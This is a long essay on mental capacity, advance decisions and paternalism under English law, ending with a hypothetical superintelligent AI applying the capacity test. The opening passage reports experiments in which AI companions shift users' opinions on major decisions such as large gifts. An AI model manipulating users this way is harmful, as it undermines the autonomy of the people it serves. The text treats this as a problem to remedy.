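The same experiments suggest two partial remedies. The AI systems lost their advantage when they had to write briefly and slowly, so a company could limit them in this way when a user was about to make a major decision. Most of the change in people's opinions also disappeared within months, so a waiting period before a large gift took effect might help. But those people had had only one short conversation, and Mrs Hall would keep talking to her companion every evening of the waiting period. Miss Allcard, by contrast, had been out of the sisterhood for six years before she sued.

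## Advance decisions and contracts that bind one's future self

Miss Allcard promised to obey somebody else, but people can also try to bind their future selves, who may think differently. Suppose Mrs Hall, while she has capacity, states in writing that she refuses a ventilator if her dementia becomes severe. This is an advance decision, a refusal of specified treatment that takes effect only if she can no longer decide for herself.

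Because she remembers her manic episode, the mathematics professor instead asks her psychiatrist to admit her to hospital the next time she stops sleeping and tries to sell the house, however strongly she objects. An instruction like this is called a self-binding directive or Ulysses contract. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens sing, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

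Mrs Hall's document would apply when she could no longer make the decision herself. The professor's would override the choice she was making at the time, and early in an episode she might still have capacity. Ms Cole would also be overriding a later choice, on a small scale, if she arranged a month ahead that nobody should let her take the £100.

### What English law allows

Under sections 24 to 26 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone aged 18 or over who has capacity can refuse a specified treatment in advance, and can describe it in everyday language. If the refusal is valid and covers the situation, it has the same force as if the person had capacity and refused at the time, so no one considers their best interests. Ruck Keene (2026), in *Advance Decisions*, mentions the case of Brenda Grant, who received artificial nutrition and hydration for 22 months against the terms of her advance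 decision. The hospital trust settled the claim by paying her family £45,000.

An advance decision can only refuse treatment. A request for treatment counts as evidence of what the person wants, but doctors don't have to follow it. An advance decision also can't prevent most compulsory treatment under the Mental Health Act, though it can block electroconvulsive therapy except in some emergencies.

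A spoken refusal can be enough for ordinary treatment. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, Mrs Hall must put her decision in writing, state that it applies even if her life is at risk, and sign it in front of a witness, who must also sign. A clear wish can fail to bind doctors if these formalities are not met. A man called D was frightened before cancer surgery and gave his sister-in-law a signed letter refusing invasive treatment that would only prolong a much reduced life. He then suffered severe brain damage. Nobody had witnessed the letter, so it was not an advance decision, although it could still help to show what was in his best interests.

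Another man, XB, had motor neurone disease and could communicate only by moving his eyes. A professional filling in a form for him entered a date in a box marked "valid until" without asking him. By the time the case reached court, that date was days away and XB could no longer make a new decision. The judge found that he had never agreed to a time limit.

The presumption of capacity also protects past decisions less than present ones. E, the woman with anorexia, had signed a witnessed document refusing tube feeding and life support. Mr Justice Peter Jackson held that a court should not uphold an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment if the evidence that the person had capacity when signing it is "doubtful or equivocal". A patient who refuses treatment today is presumed to have capacity if the evidence is evenly balanced, but the court did not uphold E's document. Ruck Keene defends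 this difference where there are proper grounds for doubt, since doctors might otherwise have to let someone die because of a document she never had the capacity to make. Heywood (2014), in *Revisiting Advance Decision Making under the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, objects that judges have discarded advance decisions on too little evidence. The woman who thought her blood was evil had also refused transfusions in writing, and her GP had confirmed that she understood the consequences.

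### When the person seems to have changed her mind

An advance decision stops being valid in three situations:

- The person withdraws it while she has capacity, which she can do by simply saying so.
- She later gives an attorney power to decide about the same treatment.
- She does "anything else clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision.

The last of these has its roots in *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), which Mr Justice Munby decided before the Act. The patient, a Jehovah's Witness, had signed a detailed and witnessed refusal of blood two years earlier. When she needed a transfusion to survive, her father asked the court to allow it. According to Heywood, she had become engaged to a Muslim, which was evidence that she had given up her faith; Ruck Keene describes her as having converted to Islam. Munby allowed the transfusion because her refusal had rested entirely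 on beliefs she no longer seemed to hold, and he thought any doubt should be resolved in favour of life. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* also use a former Jehovah's Witness as an example of inconsistent conduct.

Heywood asks what more the patient could have done, since her written refusal was recent and thorough and she had not withdrawn it. Her father had only to raise a doubt, while anyone defending the refusal needed convincing proof that it still stood. This is a fair criticism of the burden of proof, but if she had left the religion, following the document would have meant letting her die for a rule she no longer accepted.

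Munby also held that nobody can make an advance refusal irrevocable. He compared a person who tried to do so with a free man trying to sign himself into slavery. Once a patient can neither decide nor express any wishes, her refusal becomes permanent in practice, but only because nobody can then revoke it.

For years after losing the capacity to make a decision, a person may still be able to say what she wants. Mr Justice Poole (2021) faced this situation in *Re PW*, in a telephone hearing that ended at 3.25 in the morning. Mrs W was 80 and had Alzheimer's disease and a stomach tumour that might bleed fatally at any moment. With a transfusion and further treatment, she might live another five to ten years. She had signed a refusal of blood as a Jehovah's Witness in 2001 and had attended the religion's meetings until very recently. When a doctor asked whether she would accept blood to save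 her life, she said she would, "if it was clean blood". Half an hour later she told him that she would rather die and that she had made her peace with Jehovah.

Poole held that words count as well as actions, even words spoken after the person has lost capacity. He found the 2001 refusal invalid and authorised the transfusion. The doctor believed Mrs W had been thinking when she said yes and reciting formulas when she said no. She had also given her four children power of attorney in 2020, knowing they were hostile to her religion, and had not told them about her refusal. She had insisted that staff remove a "do not resuscitate" notice from her records without mentioning that she would not accept blood.

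Some of this evidence is weak. A Jehovah's Witness can want doctors to restart her heart without wanting blood. Mrs W had also withheld from her children the power to decide about life-sustaining treatment, as she might have done if she wanted her earlier refusal to govern. Her "yes" is better evidence, but she took it back within the hour. Poole answered that the refusal had to remain her *fixed* decision, and that someone who wavers may no longer have one. On that reading, an advance decision is easiest to defeat when the person who made it is confused, which is when she meant it to protect her.

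The alternative is to count only what a person did before she lost capacity. Ruck Keene points out that doctors might then have to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it.

### Asking others to overrule you

English law has no equivalent of the directive the professor wants. An advance decision can only refuse treatment, and she wants to request it. It also has no effect while she has capacity, and she can withdraw it at any time until she loses capacity. E had tried to bind herself in a small way by writing that nobody should treat contrary behaviour as a change of mind. Jackson indicated that this instruction would have been invalid even if the rest of her document had been valid.

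Many people with bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression, would like to be able to bind their future selves. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of 932 people with the diagnosis, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it. The researchers also sorted the reasons that 565 of them gave in their own words.

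| Reasons given | In favour (463 people) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking is still valid when I am ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Directives would be hard to write or carry out | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| They would disempower people or breach their rights | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |

Among respondents who gave reasons, 36% of the supporters had been detained under the Mental Health Act, compared with 25% of the opponents. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services.

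The response rate was under 6%, and people who distrust psychiatry may be less likely to join a charity's mailing list or answer its questions. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. So the survey shows that many patients want these directives, but not what share of all patients do. That is a problem for the UN committee's position that involuntary treatment always violates these patients' rights.

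Dutch law has provided for self-binding since 2008. While she is well, a patient agrees with her clinician which signs should trigger compulsory care and what that care should include. A judge must still authorise the care when those signs appear.

England has taken a milder approach. Section 44 of the Mental Health Act 2025 requires NHS England and local health bodies to arrange information about advance choice documents, and help for some people to write one. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) describes these documents as records of a patient's care preferences. The professor could use one to ask for early admission, but the new duties do not require a psychiatrist to agree.

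It will also be some time before they take effect. The Act became law on 18 December 2025, but section 44 was not among the provisions that Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act 2025* lists as starting in February 2026. It was also not in the first commencement regulations, which took effect in April, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* (2026). Kennedys' *The UK Mental Health Act 2025*, a law firm's overview, says the first major phase of reform is expected in 2027. Another firm's guide, Hempsons' *The Mental Health Act 2025*, says full implementation could take up to ten years.

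The hardest objection to a true Ulysses contract is that it may take effect while the person still has capacity. If the professor can understand and weigh what she is doing, selling her house is an unwise decision that section 1(4) protects, but if her psychiatrist waits until she has lost capacity, she may already have sold it. The survey doesn't answer this objection, because respondents who said that illness distorts their thinking were mostly describing what happens when they are unwell, not the first few days of an episode.

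Still, she has a better claim to bind herself than most people, because she has been manic before and knows what she regretted afterwards. She can also revoke the directive when the episode ends.

### Whether the earlier self should govern

Mrs Hall has never had severe dementia and would not recover from it, so she can't learn from one episode and revise her instructions before the next. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote on paternalism) thought her instructions should be followed anyway. Heywood explains the argument with Dworkin's best-known example, Margo, a 54-year-old woman with dementia who seems extremely happy. She enjoys the same books and her favourite sandwiches, and paints the same pictures. Suppose that before her illness she signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and that she now has a chest infection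 that antibiotics would cure.

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Margo's experiential interests are in enjoying things like painting and sandwiches. Her critical interests concern the kind of life she wanted to lead as a whole, by her own values. He thinks we respect autonomy because it lets people shape their lives by those values, and the years of dementia are part of the life Margo was shaping. She can no longer form a view of that life, so her last competent view still applies. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy, and he would withhold the antibiotics.

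The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that many people do not live by an overall plan. They take each day as it comes and adjust their goals when something goes wrong, including when they become ill. Margo might have adjusted to dementia too. When she signed the document, she could not discuss the actual infection with a doctor or know that she would be happy. Dresser thinks a document based on a guess about Margo's future should not outweigh the interests she has now.

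Dworkin can accept that Margo guessed wrongly about her happiness. She might have written that she did not want to spend her last years with dementia even if she enjoyed them, much as a patient might refuse a stoma because he doesn't want to become someone who is content with one. In that case, better information would not have changed her mind. The disagreement is about whether a value can still count for someone who no longer holds it and would suffer if others acted on it.

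The philosopher Derek Parfit's work suggests a more radical objection. On his view, psychological connections such as memories, intentions, beliefs and desires link a person at different times, and these connections come in degrees. Two stages of a life with few direct connections can still be continuous if an overlapping chain of strong connections from each day to the next joins them. If dementia has broken the links between the Margo who signed and the Margo who paints, perhaps they are different people, and the first had no more right to refuse antibiotics for the second than for a stranger.

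But dementia usually comes on slowly, so the chain from day to day may hold long after most of the direct connections have gone. Anyone who uses Parfit's account against Margo's document has to say that direct connection is what matters. The argument may also prove too much, because if the present Margo is a new person, it is hard to see why she should own the old one's house or be married to her husband. A more modest conclusion is that the earlier Margo's authority weakens as the connections do. Section 26 cannot reflect this, because an advance decision is either fully binding or not binding at all.

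In England, Margo's doctors would look in section 25 for a ground to treat her despite her refusal. Enjoying sandwiches is not clearly inconsistent with refusing antibiotics, though asking for them might be. The doctors could also argue that she had not anticipated being happy and would have decided differently if she had. Ruck Keene considers a similar argument, that a patient did not foresee that her later self would disagree, and warns that it comes "perilously close" to paternalism.

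### The sedative in the coffee

A Dutch case tested these arguments further, because the patient had asked a doctor to end her life. Dutch law allows a doctor to act on a written request for euthanasia after the patient can no longer express her will. The patient, who had Alzheimer's disease, had written that she wanted euthanasia and did not want to live in a home for people with dementia. In a later version, she wrote that she wanted it when *she* thought the time was right. By 2016, when she was 74 and living in a nursing home, she sometimes said that she wanted to die and at other times that it was not yet time.

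Her doctor concluded that she was suffering unbearably and could no longer understand the question. The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. During the lethal injection the woman moved, and her relatives held her while the doctor finished. Prosecutors charged the doctor, a court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court left the acquittal standing in April 2020.

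The Supreme Court held that a doctor may follow such a request if it covers the patient's current situation and the other legal conditions are met, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. The doctor may interpret the document by considering what the patient evidently meant, not just its literal words. She must also consider what the patient says and does now, since this may show that the situation is not the one the patient had in mind.

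On Dworkin's argument, the woman's written wishes have authority, but that doesn't settle what she meant by them. "When I think the time is right" may have left the choice to a later self who never clearly made it. Dresser's approach offers the doctor some support because this woman, unlike Margo, was suffering. But it would give more weight than Dworkin's would to the days when she said "not yet", and perhaps to her movement during the injection, if that was more than a reflex. Anyone who thought she had become a different person would have to say that the doctor killed someone who had never asked to die.

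The court's position lies between Dworkin's and Dresser's. It treats the earlier request as permission but also requires that the patient be suffering now. That would protect Margo, who is happy. It gives much less protection to a patient whose doctor interprets her protests as symptoms, and secretly sedating the woman removed one more chance for her to object.

### Giving up choosing for good

Mill considered a man who wants to give up control of his whole future by selling himself into slavery. The man has capacity, nobody has pressured him, and he harms no one else, so the argument of *On Liberty* seems to commit Mill to enforcing the sale. Mill rejected this, arguing that the principle of freedom cannot require that the man be "free not to be free". He reasoned that we leave a man's choices alone to respect his liberty, and this man would use his liberty to give up all future use of it.

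That can't be the whole explanation, because Mr Reid's refusal of his tablets also ends all his later choices, and English law allows it. The difference is that Mr Reid's death leaves nobody to overrule, whereas the slave goes on having wishes. To enforce the contract, a court would have to help his owner override those wishes every day, even when he says he made a terrible mistake.

Mill gave another reason in *Principles of Political Economy*. He thought that people usually judge their own interests best, but not when they decide irrevocably now what will be good for them in the distant future. Their judgement deserves trust because it draws on experience, and an irrevocable choice prevents them from using the experience that follows it. This reasoning supports the professor, who has experienced past episodes and can revise her directive between them, but it counts against a directive that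 she could never cancel.

A law against irrevocable surrender need not stop anyone from living obediently. Miss Allcard could follow the sisterhood's rules for years, and someone else could let a spouse or an AI system make all their decisions. These choices may be unwise, but a capable adult can make them again each day. Courts should refuse to hold anyone to such an arrangement once they want to leave.

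The right to leave is worth less if the arrangement weakens a person's ability to use that right. If people learn to make decisions through practice, someone who has not made one for twenty years may no longer know how to start. She may also have come to want whatever her adviser wants for her. She could revoke the arrangement at any time, but it might never occur to her.

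## Competence measured against more capable minds

Someone who lets an adviser make all her decisions has at least chosen the adviser, whereas children don't choose their parents. Parents still overrule their children, because parents understand the world much better. If that is a good enough reason, people much cleverer than ordinary adults might have the same reason to overrule ordinary adults.

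Philosophers have mostly discussed this possibility in connection with cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs, gene editing or other techniques that improve the thinking of healthy people. The argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary adults may restrict young children, and some adults with severe learning disabilities, for their own good, because these people reason much worse than they do.
2. The size of the gap justifies this, whatever the restricted person's absolute level of ability.
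3. Enhanced people could be as far above ordinary adults as ordinary adults are above the people they restrict.
4. Enhanced people could therefore restrict ordinary adults for their own good.

The second premise holds under a relative standard of competence, where a person's authority over her own life depends on how she compares with others who could decide for her. It fails under a threshold standard, which gives everyone above a set level the same authority. Suppose the ability to run one's life could be scored, and Ms Cole scores 100 and her enhanced neighbour 160. If a relative standard allows restriction at a gap of 40, the neighbour may overrule Ms Cole. Under a threshold of 80, they have equal authority.

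The relative standard has odd results. Ms Cole would lose authority over her life when the neighbour moved in, and the neighbour would lose hers if she met someone who scored 200. The standard also explains ordinary cases wrongly. A father stops his toddler from walking into a pond because she doesn't understand drowning, and he would have the same reason if he were much less clever. A gap in ability still matters, because giving a decision to someone who is no better at making it does no good, but the gap may not be enough to make interference permissible.

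So the second premise looks false, and anyone who rejects it has to say what level of ability is enough, and why.

### Schrag's search for a line

In 1977 the philosopher Francis Schrag looked for such a level between childhood and adulthood. He began with an invented explorer's report on the Namuh ("human" backwards), a people whose two classes stand for adults and children. One class rules the other, sometimes harshly, and claims to do so out of love until its subjects are fit to be freed. Almost any modern moral philosopher would condemn the society as described.

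Schrag then asked what difference could justify the arrangement. It would have to separate older people from younger ones fairly sharply, affect whether someone can live without being overruled, and appear near the usual age of majority, which he took to be 21. He found nothing that met all three conditions. Most children can walk and talk competently by six. Puberty comes later but has no clear connection with the need for protection. The ability to reason is connected with that need, but it develops so gradually that the line could as easily fall at 11 or 31. The psychologist Jean Piaget had described a stage of abstract reasoning precisely enough to test, beginning at about 12, but there was some evidence that many adults never reach it. The ability to support oneself also fails the test, because a child model might earn enough to live on and many sick or elderly adults cannot.

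One could defend the usual practice by treating freedom as a means to happiness. People with some experience of the world generally know best what will make them happy, and young children don't. Schrag thought this argument fitted the facts of development better than a sharp line, but it protects adults only while they remain good judges of their own happiness. He imagined a more complicated world in which most adults were like today's children, and a few farsighted people could tell that the rest would bitterly regret their choices about diet or family planning. Those few could then use the same argument to justify overruling everyone else.

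He considered making freedom absolute above a certain level of experience. But if the danger of disastrous choices justifies overruling people below that level, nothing guarantees that most adults will always be above it.

Schrag nevertheless kept a firm boundary between children and adults, although he saw a good case for lowering it to 14 or 15. He thought that adults who ruled other adults would almost certainly exploit them, because they would lack the natural sympathy that restrains most parents. Believing in a firm boundary makes such rule less likely. He accepted that some people would call this belief a noble lie, but everybody would hold it for their own protection.

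This is a real reason to have a line, and it resembles Mill's worry about misuse, but it doesn't show that the line is in the right place. It may also persuade the wrong people. An enhanced woman who has followed Schrag's reasoning knows that the line marks no sharp difference, and she may believe that she, at least, would not exploit anyone.

### From the farm to the city

In a 1979 article, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what entitles other people to restrict adults with mild learning disabilities. If the answer is that the others are more intelligent, gifted people may restrict average ones. A threshold avoids this, because many tasks require only a certain amount of intelligence. A genius is no more competent to sign a tenancy agreement than anyone else who understands it well enough. But Wikler pointed out that society could make the agreement simpler or more complicated, and so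 change who is competent to sign it.

Wikler applied this to enhancement in a 2009 chapter whose subtitle asks whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the main passages in his blog post *Future Incompetence* (2009). Wikler observes that people with mild or even moderate learning disabilities may not seem dull to themselves on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city. Their abilities haven't changed, but the majority has arranged city life to suit itself, and in that setting less able people "become incompetent". They then need supervision, and others take away some of their rights to protect them from dangers that the farm didn't have. Wikler asks whether an enhanced majority would be within its rights to do the same to ordinary people, presumably with humane intentions, and he answers that it would.

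In the invented scores, Ms Cole has 100 and copes well while daily life requires 80. An enhanced majority might prefer contracts with hundreds of conditional clauses and prices that change every few seconds, because its members can handle these and gain from them. If daily life came to require 130, Ms Cole would fall below the threshold even though her score had not changed.

This argument is stronger than the one from comparison because it doesn't need the second premise. The enhanced majority can accept a threshold standard and agree that superiority alone gives nobody the right to rule. It only has to apply the principle ordinary adults apply now, that others may protect people who cannot cope with the demands of daily life.

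The English test of capacity might not prevent this. In *JB*, Lord Stephens said that a person need not foresee more consequences than people of full capacity ordinarily would. If most people of full capacity were enhanced, they might ordinarily foresee much that Ms Cole would miss. The requirement that a person have an impairment might not protect her successors either. Publishers would reset the IQ scale as the population changed. If the average rose by 45 of today's points and the spread stayed the same, someone who now scores 100 would score 55. Doctors could then diagnose a learning disability in an unenhanced child who struggled with everyday life.

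### How far the argument reaches

Capacity concerns one decision at a time, and many decisions would be no harder in a society of geniuses. Mr Reid's choice about his tablets would be as simple as it is now. Ms Cole might therefore lose control of her pension but still make her own medical decisions. She would be at risk of losing those too only if enhanced doctors began to offer treatments whose effects she could not understand, even with help.

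Cleverer people would not necessarily make life more difficult for others. A modern phone is far more complicated inside than a telegraph, but a child can use one. Enhanced designers might be better than we are at making complicated things easy to use. Wikler claims that they would be entitled not to do so, because the present majority claims the same freedom. In his view, people have no natural right against every arrangement that disadvantages the less talented.

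He is right about that much, since nobody thinks we should abolish cities because some people cope better on farms. But the right to build a city does not carry a right to take away the liberties of people who then cannot cope with it. A landlord who removes the lift from a block of flats would be wrong to evict tenants in wheelchairs for being unable to use the stairs. If the majority has made a decision harder for its own benefit, it has a stronger duty to help others make that decision, for example by keeping a simple contract available alongside the complicated one. Supervision would be a last resort, in line with the Mental Capacity Act, which already requires staff to try all practicable help first.

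The enhanced majority could ask how much of our resources we are willing to spend on such help for people with learning disabilities today. Wikler suggests that we may object to humanitarian guardians only because we would be the ones under guardianship. Similarly, Hanson asks whether paternalists who think their better minds entitle them to run other people's lives would let future people with greatly enhanced minds run theirs. We could consistently accept rule by more capable minds in both cases, or demand for Sam the same accommodations that Ms Cole would want for herself.

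### Losing rights without being wronged

Politics, like contracts, can become too complicated for people. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2015) notes that we think ourselves entitled to set up democratic institutions that some adults with cognitive disabilities cannot understand. If "superenhanced" people could cooperate in much more sophisticated ways, they might be entitled to replace our institutions with theirs, even though this would shut us out of political life.

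If superenhanced people had that right, they would not wrong ordinary people by using it. Ordinary people would still be worse off, because others could permissibly do something to them that was not permissible before. Douglas calls this a kind of "metaharm". He presents the idea as one several writers have considered, and does not argue that superenhanced people would have such a right.

If enhancement would lead to institutions that unenhanced people don't understand, unenhanced people have to object before those institutions exist. Afterward, the people who run the institutions can truthfully say that the unenhanced don't understand how they work. The unenhanced could then complain only about the earlier decision to let enhancement spread without protecting them.

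Douglas doubts that this or the other harms he discusses are *obviously* enough to rule out enhancement. More able people might lower prices, speed up science and help deal with pandemics, which would benefit everyone. Enhancement might also correct injustices. In one of his examples, a racist government has kept members of a minority out of school, and a later government offers them teaching and a drug that improves learning. He thinks the harms must be weighed against such benefits. But one of the harms he lists makes Schrag's fear of exploitation more serious. If enhanced people became different enough from everyone else, they might no longer be able to sympathise with those they ruled.

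### Equal standing inside the circle

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of equality among people of unequal ability. He thought that people are owed equal justice if they have at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good, and that having more of these capacities does not entitle anyone to more. He used the example of a circle, where some points are nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property, because a point either has it or lacks it, even though it depends on something that varies by degrees.

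In 2009, Allen Buchanan, who with Dan Brock had earlier defended a risk-dependent standard of competence, took a similar view of enhancement. He treated personhood as a threshold, so enhanced people would be persons only to the same degree as we are and would have no higher moral status.

Wikler could accept all of this. A woman with advanced dementia has the same moral status as her daughter, and it is just as wrong to hurt or rob her, yet someone else may decide where she lives. Enhanced people could therefore consider us their moral equals and still manage our money. The range property would have to cover authority over one's own life as well as moral status to block his conclusion, and we would need a reason to think that ordinary adults fall within the range however complicated life becomes. The picture of the circle explains how people with different abilities could be equals if we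 already know where to draw the circle, but it doesn't give us that reason.

In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, the philosopher Greg Bognar (2025) tests liberal equality in a society where only the people who fall behind are at fault for it. Genetic enhancements are safe, effective and open to all, and the government respects civil liberties. But many people distrust the government and the scientists, refuse the enhancements, and gradually become poorer, less healthy and less intelligent than their neighbours. Bognar thinks they could keep the same rights as everyone else. Many countries already have large differences in health without similar differences in civil and political rights.

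He also rejects letting the state treat the refusal itself as a sign of incompetence. These people have the evidence and resist it, which is irrational, but he thinks they bring this irrationality on themselves, so it does not make their choice less autonomous. He argues that overruling them would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon lead to coercion.

That seems right about the refusal, but Bognar's wider claim is conditional. He says legal and political equality can survive "as long as people are able to participate in social and political life". If the majority rearranges that life for its own convenience, as Wikler expects, the refusers may no longer be able to participate. Bognar also describes relational egalitarians, who care most about whether people live together as equals. They can argue that differences this large would eventually become differences in power, and that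 one group would come to dominate the other. That prediction could be wrong, but the group with more power would also decide how complicated to make everyone's life.

### Liberalism and looking away

Gentzel (2023) replies directly to Wikler in *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, arguing that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not let enhanced people restrict the liberties of cognitively normal ones. This is a good answer to the argument from comparison because it bases authority on competence rather than superiority. By itself, however, the principle only restates the line between competence and incompetence. Wikler would say that normal people become incompetent when daily life demands more than they can manage, and liberalism would then let others restrict them. To rule this out,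 a liberal needs a reason to keep the required level of ability fixed while the world changes.

Rawls's circle gives no reason to ignore differences among the people inside it. Ian Carter, whose idea of opacity respect Cholbi used against paternalism, offers one. He thinks dignity requires others to treat a person as opaque by ignoring such differences. A person whose basic powers everyone inspects and ranks is exposed, much as if strangers could read her diary.

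Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, adds that society constructs a person's status, and should base it on the range property alone.

One worry is that opacity respect would forbid ordinary judgements, such as a teacher assessing a pupil or an employer assessing an applicant. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, distinguishes two versions of opacity respect. In the first, only the state must treat people as opaque. In the second, both individuals and the state must ignore a person's most basic abilities as an agent, and the state must also ignore some less basic ones. Under the second version, an employer could decide that Ms Cole is a poor accountant, but could not treat her as less entitled to run her own life.

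Opacity respect would stop Ms Cole's neighbour from citing her own score of 160, provided that Ms Cole is already above the threshold. But it doesn't set the threshold, and a range can start at 130 as well as at 80. Someone has to examine Mrs Hall's abilities to find out whether she is above the threshold, and may stop examining them only if she is. Enhanced people could respect one another's opacity while they examined everyone else, just as adults today rarely question one another's competence but often test people with dementia.

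### Why the line falls just below most of us

Nearly all the people who set the existing threshold for competence are above it, many of them not far above. That should make them suspicious of it, especially since Schrag found no natural break there. To be more than a restatement of their own position, a threshold needs a reason that they would still accept if it placed them below the threshold.

In *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (2026), Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum divide competence into two rights. The first is the power to change what others may do to you, for instance by consenting to an injection. The second is a claim against being overruled for your own good. They think the first requires only the capacity to value something, which means believing it is worthwhile and treating it as a reason to act, while the second requires the capacity to be responsible for your actions.

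They illustrate the difference with Medhi, an imaginary man with moderate dementia who takes great pride in helping others. He has given blood for years and knows what it involves. He also has leukaemia and could join an early trial of a new drug. He cannot understand that the trial is mainly meant to find out what the drug does to the body, and he is convinced that the drug will cure him. Medhi can consent to both giving blood and joining the trial, because he can value helping people. But he cannot be responsible for the decision about the trial, so others may overrule him if joining would be bad for him. That reason for overruling him does not apply to giving blood.

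Responsibility matters because a responsible person can refuse help and accept the consequences. Bromwich and Millum think that the harm she risks should then normally stop counting as a reason to interfere. They don't think the value of making one's own choices could exclude the harm in this way. If choosing were just one part of a good life, a paternalist could weigh it against the harm and still decide to overrule the person, and an enhanced paternalist might weigh the two very accurately.

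This reason for drawing the line doesn't depend on how capable other people are. If Ms Cole drives into a wall, she cannot excuse herself by saying that her neighbour would have braked sooner. Her neighbour's ability doesn't reduce her responsibility, so it doesn't reduce her claim to decide for herself. Enhanced people who wanted to hold her to her debts and punish her crimes would also have to let her make her own mistakes.

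They might do neither, and treat her as we treat a nine-year-old. But they would then need to show that she could not understand what she was doing or act on reasons, and on most matters that would be false.

The account is less secure against Wikler's argument. People are responsible for a decision only if they know roughly what its consequences are likely to be. If Ms Cole cannot understand how a contract will affect her, she may not be responsible for the result. She would then lose her claim against interference over that contract, but keep it over everything she still understood. Bromwich and Millum also accept that others may sometimes overrule even a fully competent adult, if the interference is minor and prevents very grave harm. People with much better foresight could find many more such occasions than we do.

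A lower threshold for competence would be harder to move. Ms Cole's ability to value her garden or her friends does not depend on how complicated contracts are. If the capacity to value were enough for both of Bromwich and Millum's rights, no rearrangement of society could take her authority away. The UN committee, which would not let any test of ability remove a person's legal capacity, would protect her even more fully. But the same rule would let Medhi join the drug trial on the mistaken belief that it will cure him. Schrag's fear of exploitation is a reason to accept some mistakes of this kind, since a threshold far below most of us leaves cleverer people less room to abuse their power. Such a threshold would also commit us to giving people with dementia more authority over their own lives than most of us now do.

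## Applying the capacity test beside a superintelligent AI

A superintelligent AI is a hypothetical system that far exceeds humans in almost all intellectual tasks. A court deciding what people ordinarily understand could not count such a system, though it could count enhanced people, who would still be people. No court has considered what would happen if a superintelligent AI assessed an ordinary adult under the Mental Capacity Act, so any answer is an interpretation of the Act's wording, not settled law.

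Suppose Ms Cole, who is healthy, wants to leave a secure job and spend her savings on opening a café. The AI predicts a 97% chance that she will go bankrupt within three years, and its past forecasts of this kind have been well calibrated. It also predicts a long chain of later effects on her health, friendships and pension, and rates the plan as disastrous by her own values. Ms Cole hears all this and still wants to sign the lease.

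### Foreseeable to whom

Section 3(4) requires Ms Cole to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of her decision, but it does not specify who must be able to foresee them. If the standard is what the AI can foresee, she will fail the test, because the AI might trace 4,000 consequences of opening the café and she could keep perhaps 20 in mind. Her bank manager, the judge and anyone else facing a decision of any importance would fail too. The presumption of capacity would then protect nobody, which Parliament cannot have intended.

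Lord Stephens's limit in *JB* rules out this reading, because a person need not foresee more than people of full capacity ordinarily would. But Ms Cole would still have to understand that the AI forecasts that she will go bankrupt and that its forecasts are usually right. Similarly, a patient with pneumonia could not work out for herself how likely she is to die without antibiotics, but she has to understand the risk once her doctor has explained it. Ms Cole would not have to follow the AI's calculations, just as the patient does not have to know how antibiotics kill bacteria.

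The courts also require a person to understand only the salient information. Mr Justice Baker said in KK's case that a person does not have to weigh every detail of the options, so the likely bankruptcy would matter but most of the 4,000 consequences would not. Someone must explain the salient points in a form that suits Ms Cole and give her all practicable help to decide. An AI that can foresee her bankruptcy can presumably explain it better than any human assessor, so it would have to do more to help her understand before it could claim that she cannot. But its explanation might also persuade her, and it would then be hard to tell whether she had understood the forecast or just given in.

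Ms Cole might understand the forecast and not believe it. Under *Hemachandran v Thirumalesh*, disbelief can count against a patient who rejects a medical consensus. One AI's forecast is not a consensus, and no human could check its reasoning, but people could see how often its earlier forecasts had come true. If 1,000 people had opened cafés against its advice and 970 had gone bankrupt, a judge might think Ms Cole's disbelief as unreasonable as rejecting a medical consensus.

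If she does believe the forecast, she may still give it little weight, as C did with her chance of recovery. The AI might study how she reached her decision and find that she had made up her mind before she heard the forecast. That is probably true of many decisions that nobody questions, and on Mr Justice MacDonald's approach it would not show that she was unable to weigh the information.

### Whether an ordinary adult could count as impaired

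Ms Cole's best protection is section 2(1), because failing the functional test would not matter unless an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain caused the failure. No doctor would say she has either. Whether section 2(1) would still protect her beside a much more capable AI depends on what people compare her with.

If an impairment is a failure to do what human brains normally do, the AI makes no difference, just as nobody is visually impaired because hawks see further. Comparing her with the rest of the population gives the same answer, since the AI is not part of it. But clinicians diagnosing a learning disability also look at how well someone copes with everyday life, and AI could change how well people cope. If banks and shops came to deal mainly with their customers' AI systems, people who refused to use one might struggle as much as Sam does now. This is Wikler's argument with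 machines in place of an enhanced majority. The risk of being judged impaired is greatest for a minority, because a difficulty that nearly everyone shares is hard to call an impairment.

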